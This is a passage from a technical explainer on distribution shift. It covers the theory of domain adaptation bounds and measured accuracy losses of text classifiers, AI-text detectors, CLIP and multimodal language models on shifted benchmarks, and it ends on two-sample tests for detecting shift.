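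These stored statistics do not match those of corrupted images. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 on clean images and 3 on foggy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Normalising with the clean-image values gives the feature a mean of 1 instead of 0 on foggy images. If the feature is roughly normally distributed, a unit in the next layer that responds to values above 1 will respond to 50% of inputs instead of 16%. Later layers pass such errors on.

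Schneider and colleagues tested this explanation on ImageNet-C, which corrupts ImageNet photographs in 15 ways at five levels of severity. Replacing the recorded statistics with those of the corrupted images raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 39.2% to 50.7%. The labelled training data and learned weights did not change, so outdated statistics must have caused at least 11.5 points of the loss. Errors were also more frequent for corruptions that moved the statistics further.

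This mechanism matters less for some newer models. Schneider and colleagues found almost no gain for a network that was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Transformers, the type of network behind most text classifiers and many versions of CLIP, usually normalise each input by its own statistics, so they have no stored averages to go out of date.

CLIP still fails on corrupted images. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026) argue that it tends to place a distorted image close to the text vector of a wrong label, with high confidence. They attribute this to training on captions, which rewards CLIP for capturing meaning and leaves it with less low-level visual detail than models trained on images alone. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the near-certain errors they plot come from CLIP after an adaptation method that itself makes predictions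 more confident.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues derived an upper limit on the target error that brings several of these mechanisms together. For every classifier f in a model class,

Rₜ(f) ≤ Rₛ(f) + D + λ

Rₛ(f) is the source error. D is the distance between the two input distributions, as far as this model class can detect it. To compute it, one takes two classifiers from the class, finds how often they disagree on the source and on the target, and takes the difference. D is the largest difference for any pair. The best joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. If f* is that classifier, the proof is short:

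Rₜ(f) ≤ Rₜ(f*) + share of target inputs on which f and f* disagree

≤ Rₜ(f*) + share of source inputs on which f and f* disagree + D

≤ Rₜ(f*) + Rₛ(f*) + Rₛ(f) + D

The first two terms of the last line add up to λ. A developer can estimate Rₛ(f) from labelled source data and D from unlabelled inputs. These estimates add an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. Estimating λ requires target labels.

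In the interval example with a single cut, the source error is 2.5%, D is 90% and λ is 50%. These add up to a limit of 142.5% on the target error, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 100%. If the model class is intervals instead, the source error, λ and the true target error are all zero, but D is still 90%. A large distance therefore does not mean that a classifier will fail.

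A classifier can also fail when the distance is small. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) alternate source and target inputs along a line, and label every source input negative and every target input positive. No input occurs in both, so covariate shift holds. If the points are close together, every stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of source and target inputs, and D is close to zero for models that make a single cut. The best classifier on the source makes no errors there but gets almost every target input wrong. The bound still holds because λ is close to 1. They also prove that, under covariate shift, neither a small D alone nor a small λ alone can guarantee success for any method that lacks target labels.

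Training a model to make D small can raise λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. A classifier that labels inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no errors on either. A representation that adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs makes the two distributions identical, but now the source is positive above 0.5 and the target below it. Any classifier's answer at a given point is then right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so its two error rates always add up to 100%.

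Zhao and colleagues prove that a similar conflict arises whenever label proportions differ between source and target. Suppose 3% of source comments and 30% of target comments are hateful. If the source and target representations have exactly the same distribution, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of comments in both, so its source and target error rates must add up to at least 27%.

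## How much accuracy do text classifiers lose?

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues puts an upper limit on the target error but does not predict it, so researchers measure the loss on benchmarks. A text benchmark for covariate shift needs one task, one labelling procedure, and a known difference between source and target. Researchers usually collect labelled texts tagged by, for example, author, topic, platform or year, then train on some tags and test on others. If the same procedure produced all the labels, a fall in accuracy comes from the change in inputs. Many benchmarks instead combine existing datasets that use the same labels but had different annotators and guidelines, so a change in the labelling rule may cause part of the fall.

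The measured loss also depends on the comparison. Most papers compare a model's accuracy on held-out source texts with its accuracy on target texts. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out that this gap also reflects any difference in difficulty between the two sets of texts. They prefer to compare the model with one trained on target texts, using the same target test set for both. This requires many labelled target texts, so they often had to use the usual comparison.

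Tests on Amazon reviews show that the measured loss depends on which accuracies are compared. Researchers trained BERT, a language model, to predict star ratings from reviews in four product categories, including books and electronics. Its accuracy was 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, which was not in the training data. The usual comparison, between these two figures, gives a loss of only 0.2 points. But a model trained on clothing reviews reached 83.0% on clothing, which puts the loss at about 8 points. On beauty products, also absent from its training data, the four-category model's accuracy was 83.1%, higher than on the categories it was trained on.

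### Toxic comments and product reviews

The CivilComments dataset in WILDS contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it counted as toxic. Koh and colleagues divided the articles at random into training, validation and test sets, so the test comments come from new articles but the same platform and mostly the same year. DistilBERT, trained on 269,038 comments, classified 92.2% of the test comments correctly.

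The benchmark's main measure is accuracy on the group that the classifier labels least accurately. The 16 groups are the toxic comments and the harmless comments that mention each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, 36 points below the average. Part of the gap arises because toxic comments are rare, which biases the classifier towards the label "harmless". When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and harmless comments equally often in training, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%.

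The groups behind the 36-point gap depend on the label, so the gap does not measure covariate shift. In a stream of only toxic comments, p(y|x) differs from the source for every borderline comment. Groups defined only by the identity mentioned avoid this problem, because the mention is part of the input. Koh and colleagues report results by identity for a version of DistilBERT trained to balance its errors on the two labels, which has an average accuracy of 90.2%. Combining its results on toxic and harmless comments gives an accuracy of about 75% for comments that mention Black people and 90% for comments that mention Christians. This classifier would therefore be about 16 points less accurate on a stream in which every comment mentioned Black people than on the source.

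The labelling rule was probably constant, since one procedure produced all the labels and the split was random. Some groups may be harder to classify, for example because annotators disagree more often about them. Koh and colleagues could not check this by training a model on each group, because the groups were too small.

The Amazon dataset in WILDS includes test reviews by people who are not in the training set. DistilBERT was trained on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people to predict ratings from one to five stars. Its accuracy was 74.7% on new reviews by the same people and 71.9% on reviews by 1,334 other people, a drop of 2.8 points.

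The differences between individual reviewers were much larger. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 100%, and for the reviewer at the 10th percentile it was 53.8%. Chance explains some of this spread, because each reviewer had only 75 test reviews. If the classifier had been equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. For reviewers from the training set, accuracy at the 10th percentile was only 57.3%, so most of the disparity does not come from testing on new reviewers.

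The labelling rule probably varied between reviewers, because each one chose the stars for their own reviews. One review in the dataset calls a pair of shoes decent, complains that the colour fades very quickly, and gives five stars. Another customer might have written the same text and given three stars. The 2.8 points may therefore include some concept shift.

Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large losses for WILDS, so it does not show how much accuracy classifiers lose under a typical shift. They also tested shifts over time in reviews but left them out because the losses were small. BERT trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 was 76.0% accurate on reviews from 2014 to 2018, and a model trained on the later period was at most 1.1 points better in any year. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, the largest such difference was 3.1 points.

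### GLUE-X and BOSS

Losses are larger in benchmarks that take source and target data from different datasets. In *GLUE-X* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained models on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, and tested them on 15 other datasets with matching labels. For sentiment, for example, they trained on short excerpts from film reviews and tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart.

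The best of 19 fine-tuned models, ELECTRA-large, scored 89.18 on the source tasks and 74.62 on the targets. Across all 19 models, the target score was on average 20% (not 20 points) lower than the source score. The scores are not purely accuracies, because one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, uses a correlation coefficient. ELECTRA-large scored only 37.85 on that task's target but was 94.67% accurate on the sentiment targets, a large difference between tasks that the average doesn't show.

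Yang and colleagues also gave human annotators instructions and a few examples from the source dataset, then asked them to label 1,000 texts from each target dataset. The human score fell from 87.10 to 80.14, about half the fall of the best model. People who follow the source guidelines will disagree with the target labels if the texts are harder or if the target's annotators followed different guidelines. The second explanation is plausible in GLUE-X. Its paraphrase task, for instance, uses pairs of sentences from news stories and pairs of questions from the website Quora as targets for each other, and the two datasets may have used different definitions of "means the same". The best model's 14.6-point drop is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the loss caused by the change in inputs.

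A year later, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that earlier benchmarks used shifts that were too mild. They designed a procedure to find clearly different and harder shifts, and used it to build BOSS, which covers five tasks, including sentiment and toxicity, with 20 datasets. Each task has one large source dataset and three targets, according to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). Because the targets are separate datasets, confidence that the labelling rule stayed fixed is low here too. The targets were also chosen to be hard, so the average loss is larger than a developer should expect from an arbitrary change of platform.

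### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model used as a zero-shot classifier has no labelled source data to overfit to, though its accuracy may still vary from one kind of text to another. If a fine-tuned classifier is 90% accurate on the source and 70% on the target, and a zero-shot model is 80% accurate on both, the zero-shot model is the better choice for the target.

Yuan and colleagues tested five large language models on the BOSS benchmark. Smaller fine-tuned models were significantly more accurate on the source data when they had enough labelled examples from it, but large models given a few examples in the prompt (in-context learning) did better on the target data. The large models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so this result is weak evidence of how large the difference is today.

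The gap has also narrowed for fine-tuned models, at least on some older tests. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) covers 19 models fine-tuned on nine classification datasets. The models no longer failed on fourteen of the test sets, but they still failed on many others. Sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) had the least room for improvement.

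Such results are hard to interpret for the largest models because their pre-training data may have included the test texts, and Yang and colleagues note that developers often do not disclose what they trained on. It is also unclear which texts count as outside the distribution of a model trained on much of the web. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) cites several papers that argue the usual tests are not demanding enough for these models, and instead measures shifts in what users ask.

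Fine-tuned classifiers can still lose a great deal of accuracy over longer periods, as Liu, Han and Huang (2026) show in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*. They trained classifiers on the earliest part of each of three collections and tested them on later parts. The collections were hospital discharge notes with diagnosis codes (2008–2019), European Union laws with 21 topics (1958–2016), and abstracts of computer science preprints with 30 subject categories (1991–2025). Because a text could have several labels, they used the micro-F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned labels that were right) and recall (the share of right labels that the model assigned), pooled over all labels.

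| Texts | Trained early, tested early | Trained early, tested late | Trained late, tested late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | 59.3 | 52.9 | 76.7 |
| EU laws | 81.1 | 64.5 | 86.1 |
| Preprint abstracts | 62.4 | 45.9 | 72.2 |

The usual comparison of the first two columns of scores gives losses of 6 to 17 points. Models trained on the later texts scored 22 to 26 points higher than the old ones on the same test sets, so the later texts were not harder in themselves. Some of that advantage may come from differences in the amount of training data. On the EU laws, performance dropped more for rare labels, and the macro-F1 score, which gives each label equal weight, fell from 67.0 to 46.8.

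Changes in the labelling rule probably cause some of these losses. The older hospital notes used an earlier version of the diagnosis codes, which Liu and colleagues converted to the newer one. Indexers assigned topics to EU laws over several decades, and preprint authors choose their own categories, whose boundaries move as fields change.

These results do not settle whether current large language models avoid such losses. Liu and colleagues trained their classifiers on old labels. A prompted model would not have learned the task from those labels, but it would still have to match the labelling practice of the later period.

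### Detecting AI-written text

An AI-text detector classifies a text as written by a person or by a language model. In July 2026, Shen, Wang and colleagues showed in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* that a strong detector can fail badly when only the topic changes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and found that it matched or beat most detectors designed for the task when the training and test texts came from the same benchmark.

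Their main test used MAGE, a benchmark of 437,000 texts from ten domains, including Reddit arguments, news summaries, stories and Yelp reviews, with machine text from 27 language models. They trained the detector on nine domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The two labels and the 27 generators stayed the same throughout.

The detector classified 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts from the ten held-out domains. For 99.4% of them, it gave a probability of at most 5% or at least 95% that a machine wrote the text. Only 69% of these near-certain predictions were right. Of the about 3,100 that were wrong, 3,019 were for human texts that the detector rated at least 95% likely to be machine-written, which is 60.4% of all the human texts.

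The detector looked much better by the usual summary measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. It averaged 0.934 over the held-out domains, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every human text scored 0.97 and every machine text 0.999, AUROC would be 1, but a detector with a cutoff of 0.5 would flag every human text as machine-written. Shen and colleagues also computed AUROC separately for each domain, so it did not reflect that human texts got higher scores on new topics than on familiar ones.

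A detector can also have a high AUROC despite errors at the top of its ranking. Suppose that 5 of 100 human texts score higher than all 100 machine texts, and the other 95 score lower than all of them. AUROC is 0.95. But if a school will accept only one false accusation per 100 human texts, it must set the cutoff above every machine text, and the detector catches none. Shen and colleagues also report the share of machine texts caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts. That share fell from 80.1% on familiar domains to 58.8% on held-out ones, and to 27.4% on news summaries, the worst domain.

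Even the 58.8% is optimistic for a detector in use, because it depends on choosing a cutoff from labelled human texts on the new topic. A user who keeps the old cutoff gets the 60.4% false accusation rate instead.

Shen and colleagues ran other tests in which the generators changed as well. The figures of 99.4%, 69% and 60.4% do not apply to these. The table gives results for RoBERTa-large, trained on MAGE in every row:

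| Test texts | What changed | AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE, same domains | Nothing | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| MAGE, held-out domain | Topic | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| HC3 (answers to questions) | Topic and generator | 0.988 | 89.6% |
| Peer reviews | Topic and generators | 0.931 | 52.9% |
| MIRAGE (mixed domains) | Topic and generators | 0.787 | 24.2% |
| FAID (academic texts) | Topic and generators | 0.718 | 3.8% |

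The detector did better on HC3 than on its own benchmark, probably because HC3's machine texts all come from an early version of ChatGPT and are easier to recognise. Even when Shen and colleagues trained on the other benchmarks combined, the best AUROC on MAGE was 0.610.

A separate test on FAID suggests that a new topic can matter more than a new generator. A smaller RoBERTa sorted texts into human, machine and collaborative with 93.7% accuracy on student theses and paper abstracts, the kinds of text it was trained on. Accuracy was 92.7% on similar texts from unseen generators, but fell to 72.7% on English-language test essays from familiar generators.

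In the MAGE test on held-out domains, the labels kept their meaning as consistently as in any benchmark here, because they record who or what wrote each text and no annotator had to judge it. But the test sets contained equal numbers of human and machine texts, so if the training data contained more machine text, label shift may have caused some of the misclassification of human texts as machine-written. The result also comes from a single training run per domain. Labels are less comparable across benchmarks, because MIRAGE includes human texts that a language model has only polished, and FAID has a separate label for collaborative writing.

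Labelled texts from the new topic help somewhat. Shen and colleagues adapted a detector using ten labelled texts of each kind, then combined the adapted version with the original. The combination detected 69.0% of machine-generated texts on held-out MAGE domains, up from 58.8%.

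## How much accuracy do vision-language classifiers lose?

Most measurements for vision-language classifiers come from variants of ImageNet, which keep some or all of its 1,000 classes but change the pictures. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the accuracy of one version of CLIP, used as a zero-shot classifier, on the main variants.

| Test set | Pictures | CLIP's accuracy |
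|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original photographs | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by nearly the same procedure | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions of 200 classes | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong | 47.9% |
| ImageNet-C | Photographs with added noise, blur, fog and so on | 25.5% |

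CLIP probably does better on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because ImageNet-R has fewer classes, so the difference in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of the shift. Researchers also often use ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from random angles.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Detecting Covariate Shifts with Vision-Language Foundation Models*, call six datasets derived from ImageNet "covariate-shifted". The term fits sketches, renditions and ObjectNet well, since someone who labels a photograph of a hammer "hammer" will give a drawing of one the same label. It also fits ImageNet-C when the corruption is mild. But each corrupted image keeps the label of the clean photograph, and an annotator might be unable to give that label from a heavily corrupted image alone.

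ImageNet-A fits the definition of covariate shift less well, because its builders selected images by whether a model's answer matched the label, which can change p(y|x). Suppose that half of a group of near-identical pictures are labelled "husky" and half "wolf", and that ResNet-50 answers "husky" for all of them. The filter keeps only the pictures labelled "wolf", so the probability of that label rises from 50% to 100%.

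Researchers also often test CLIP on aircraft models, flower species or car makes, which Huang and colleagues rightly put in a separate category. The labels are new, so there is no shared labelling rule that could stay fixed. CLIP may score low on aircraft only because it never learned what the names refer to.

### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on ImageNet also tend to be more accurate on its variants. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch may therefore come from a generally better model, and not from one that copes better with the shift. Effective robustness separates the two:

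ρ(f) = accₜ(f) − β(accₛ(f))

Here accₛ(f) and accₜ(f) are the model's accuracies on the source and target test sets. The function β gives the expected target accuracy at each source accuracy. It is a curve fitted to ordinary models, usually ones trained on ImageNet.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. An ordinary model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore reach about 63% on ImageNet-V2. A CLIP model that falls from 75% to 69% is 6 points above that expected accuracy, and this difference is its effective robustness. An ordinary model that scores 63% has an effective robustness of zero, although it has lost 12 points.

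*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts effective robustness with relative robustness, the gain in target accuracy from a technique. If a technique raises a model from 75% to 80% on ImageNet and from 63% to 68% on ImageNet-V2, its relative robustness is 5 points. If ordinary models with 80% on ImageNet also reach 68% on ImageNet-V2, the model's effective robustness is still zero.

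A model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. If the ordinary model above guessed at random on half the images, its accuracy would fall to about 37.5% on ImageNet and 31.5% on ImageNet-V2, and the gap between them would shrink from 12 points to 6. If ordinary models with 37.5% on ImageNet reach 27% on ImageNet-V2, the half-guessing model has an effective robustness of 4.5 points. Fang and colleagues varied CLIP's prompts in more than a hundred experiments and found that some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing in random guesses would have.

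The measure also depends on the source test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from Flickr. The CLIP models look more robust when source accuracy is measured on ImageNet, and the ImageNet models look more robust when it is measured on YFCC. A model tends to do badly on a source test set unlike its training data, so β predicts a low target accuracy that is easy to exceed.

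### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

In 2021 OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101, an image network trained on ImageNet. The two had the same accuracy on ImageNet. As the test pictures moved further from ImageNet, the ResNet lost more and more accuracy, while CLIP stayed fairly accurate. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) advises caution about this result because OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so outsiders could not check how much of it resembled the test sets.

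Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and CLIP's contrastive loss, which rewards the model for placing an image close to its caption. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images, since training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

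To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images with this text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same images with class labels. Both models were roughly as accurate on shifted test sets as ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The model trained on captions was 31.5% accurate on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch.

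Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from training. They trained a model on the YFCC images without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same images with full captions. They concluded that the distribution of the training images causes nearly all of CLIP's robustness. All of these models are much weaker than OpenAI's, but comparing models trained on the same images is a sound way to isolate the effect of language. The experiments don't show which property of the images matters.

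One obvious possible explanation is that web-scale data contain pictures like those in the tests. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned web images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. To measure the effect, they started with about 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they then deleted every web image that resembled it more closely than its nearest ImageNet training image did, which removed 8.3 million images in total.

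When Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without images that closely resembled the test images, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model was 68.3% accurate on ImageNet, and an ordinary model with that ImageNet accuracy would classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP's effective robustness, the gap between its accuracy and the ordinary model's, was therefore still about 31 points. They concluded that close similarity to the test images was not the main cause of this robustness.

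A year later some of the same researchers showed that this test had been too lenient. Deleting the sketches of dogs that resembled a test image had left sketches of cats and houses in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that about 11 million renditions had remained after an even larger deletion, which covered six test sets at once. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, trained classifiers on these labels, and used them to extract 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures. The test sets in this comparison are ones from which they had removed pictures of the wrong kind:

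| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions, such as drawings, lost more than half its accuracy on them. On photographs, including those in ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it was as robust as CLIP trained on a mixture of photographs and renditions. Training on varied photographs seems to explain CLIP's robustness to new photographs, and training on renditions explains most of its robustness to renditions. The ratio between the accuracies of the photograph-only and random-sample models stayed stable from 4 million to 57 million training images. Larger datasets could still behave differently, but the trend gives no sign of this.

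The size of a shift therefore depends on the model's own source distribution. The same classifiers, at their default settings, estimate that renditions make up 13.9% of the LAION images and 1.2% of ImageNet's training set. If the target consists only of renditions, the target-to-source density ratio for renditions as a group is about 7 for CLIP and about 85 for an ImageNet model. ImageNet-Sketch is a moderate covariate shift for CLIP and a severe one for an ImageNet model.

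### When only one of two inputs changes

When a classifier receives an image and a text together, either can shift. How they are paired can also shift while the images and texts themselves stay the same. Suppose half of all memes say "Time to take out the rubbish" over a photograph of bins, and the other half say "Meet our new neighbours" over a photograph of a family. If people swap the captions, each photograph and caption is as common as before, but the first caption now insults the family. Comparing only the images or only the texts would not reveal this shift.

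Hateful meme detection is the best-known classification task of this kind. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* that large multimodal models generalise poorly to new memes, which they attribute to memes' dependence on news and social trends. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tests the shift directly by training classifiers on PrideMM and testing them on Hateful Memes, a dataset with the same two labels. Its method was 3.1 points more accurate on Hateful Memes than the best rival, but this doesn't show how much accuracy either method lost between datasets. The two datasets may also define "hateful" differently.

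Losses are clearer in image-text entailment, where a classifier decides whether a picture supports a sentence. For *VolDoGer*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to turn photographs of football into cartoons, pencil drawings and oil paintings. A CLIP-based classifier trained on the photographs was 73.1% accurate on photographs, 61.6% on pencil drawings, 60.9% on oil paintings and 55.9% on cartoons. On yes-or-no questions about pictures, accuracy fell from 58.2% on photographs to between 49% and 50% on the other styles, which is about chance.

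These losses of 11 to 17 points on entailment do not come from covariate shift alone, because a multimodal language model rechecked the labels for each new picture and replaced those it judged wrong, whereas people had labelled the photographs. Choi and colleagues also had the sentences paraphrased, so both the pictures and the text changed. The test set has 856 sentences but only 78 pictures in each style, so the differences between styles are uncertain.

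A model may also appear robust to a shift in the image because it mostly uses the text. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, altered the images in multiple-choice questions in 133 ways and left the text unchanged. They also ran each model with no image at all. The difference between its accuracy with the original image and with none is its visual gain. Their results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, on two sets of questions show why this baseline matters:

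| | MMBench (mostly perception) | MMMU-Pro (mostly reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 90.2% | 35.2% |
| No image | 42.0% | 23.8% |
| Most harmful alteration | 60.0% | 26.2% |
| Loss as a share of visual gain | 63% | 79% |

The worst alteration lowered accuracy by 30 points on MMBench and 9 on MMMU-Pro. But it removed a larger share of the image's contribution on MMMU-Pro, where the image had contributed little to begin with. The 9-point loss is probably partly due to chance, because these are the largest of 133 losses and the MMMU-Pro sample has only 532 questions.

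How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. Averaged over nine models, a mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, reduced accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points, while a severe loss of brightness reduced it by 1.6. Turning the image upside down reduced accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded alterations did at their highest severity. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on images being upright. Part of the loss may come from the scoring, which kept the original answers even though flipping an image changes the right answer to any question about what is at the top.

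### Multimodal language models as classifiers

A multimodal large language model can classify an image by choosing from a list of classes in its prompt. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, tested several such models on the ImageNet variants, alongside OpenCLIP-H, a large open version of CLIP:

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
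| OpenCLIP-H | 84.4% | 78.3% | 73.2% | 93.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 71.6% | 67.3% | 84.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 75.8% | 69.4% | 82.1% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 49.2% | 48.2% | 47.1% | 65.1% | 34.5% |

GPT-4o lost 5.6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, 9.9 on sketches and 14.7 on corrupted images. OpenCLIP-H lost slightly more on each but was still more accurate than GPT-4o on all three. These models are several generations old, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how current models perform.

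Gemini's gain on ImageNet-V2, where most models lose accuracy, suggests that the test set-up can matter as much as the shift. Ramachandran and colleagues put several images into each prompt, and one model, o4-mini, improved when they used fewer. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that the ImageNet labels matter too. When they relabelled the images of 625 classes and accepted any correct label, GPT-4o's accuracy on those images rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02, an image model trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 90%.

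GPT-4o gained 6 points from better labels, about as much as it lost on ImageNet-V2. Unlike a model trained on ImageNet, a language model mostly hasn't learned the quirks of ImageNet's labels, so wrong labels in the source test set lower the language model's source accuracy but not the ImageNet model's. This makes the language model's loss under shift look smaller than it is. Without corrected labels for the variants as well, nobody can tell how much of the language models' apparent robustness is real.

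Similarity between training and test data is also a problem here. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these models match or beat specialised methods on standard tests with changes of image style, but notes that the models' training data may have included those styles.

Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, tried to bound the risk of these models in terms of the two inputs. Their measure of quality, effective mutual information, is the information that the model's answers share with the queries, minus the information that the reference answers share with them. In the simplest case, they prove that the fall in this quantity from source to target is at most

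H × (√D(images) + √D(texts)) + 8Δ^(1/4)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the source and target distributions of one input. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. H measures how varied the answers to a single query can be, and Δ measures how much the model's answers differ overall from the reference answers.

The simple version of the bound assumes that the labelling rule, the distribution of images given a text, and the distribution of texts given an image all stay fixed. By Bayes' rule, p(image) / p(text) = p(image|text) / p(text|image) for any pair that occurs. If both conditionals are fixed, this ratio is fixed too, so image frequencies cannot change while text frequencies stay the same. The simple version therefore cannot cover a shift in the images alone. A longer version covers it, with extra terms for changes in the pairing and in the labelling rule.

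Oh and colleagues tested four versions of LLaVA, an open multimodal model, under 61 shifts. For the artificial shifts, they blurred or frosted the images and added typing errors to the questions. For the natural ones, they used more varied pictures and translated the questions into six languages. Performance fell more under larger shifts, and more when both inputs shifted than when only one did. The simple bound correlated with the estimated fall in effective mutual information at 0.75 for the artificial shifts and 0.57 for the natural ones. Most of these shifts break the bound's assumptions, so the correlations are empirical and don't confirm the theorem. Effective mutual information is only a proxy for the quality of open-ended answers. Its rank correlation with how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to the reference answer ranged from 0.46 to 0.79, depending on the model and the kind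 of shift. None of these tests measured accuracy on a fixed list of labels.

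## How is a change in inputs detected without labels?

Researchers measured the losses described so far on labelled test sets. A platform usually has only a stream of new, unlabelled inputs, so it can directly check only whether p(x) has changed. The standard tool is a two-sample test, which compares a reference sample from the source, such as 1,000 comments from last year, with a recent sample from the stream. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. A statistic measures how much the samples differ, and the test raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets the false-alarm rate, often 5%, which is the probability of an alarm when the distribution has not changed. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when the distribution has changed.

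A permutation test is a common way to set the threshold. It pools the two samples, shuffles the labels "reference" and "recent", and recomputes the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. It raises an alarm if the real statistic is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. If nothing has changed, the labels are arbitrary, so false alarms occur about 5% of the time. The reference sample should not contain training examples, because a classifier is often more confident on those than on new inputs, and the test would then detect a difference even without a shift.

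### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares samples of a single number, such as the probability that a comment filter gives to "hateful". Let Fₛ(z) be the share of reference comments that score z or less, and Fₜ(z) the same share for recent comments. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max |Fₛ(z) − Fₜ(z)|, over all scores z

Suppose the gap is widest at a score of 0.2, where 70% of reference comments and 60% of recent ones score 0.2 or less. Then Z, the widest gap, is 0.10. With n comments in each sample, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.19 for 100 comments and 0.06 for 1,000. A gap of 0.10 therefore raises an alarm with 1,000 comments but not with 100. With 100,000 comments the threshold is 0.006, so a busy platform will get alarms for differences too small to matter.

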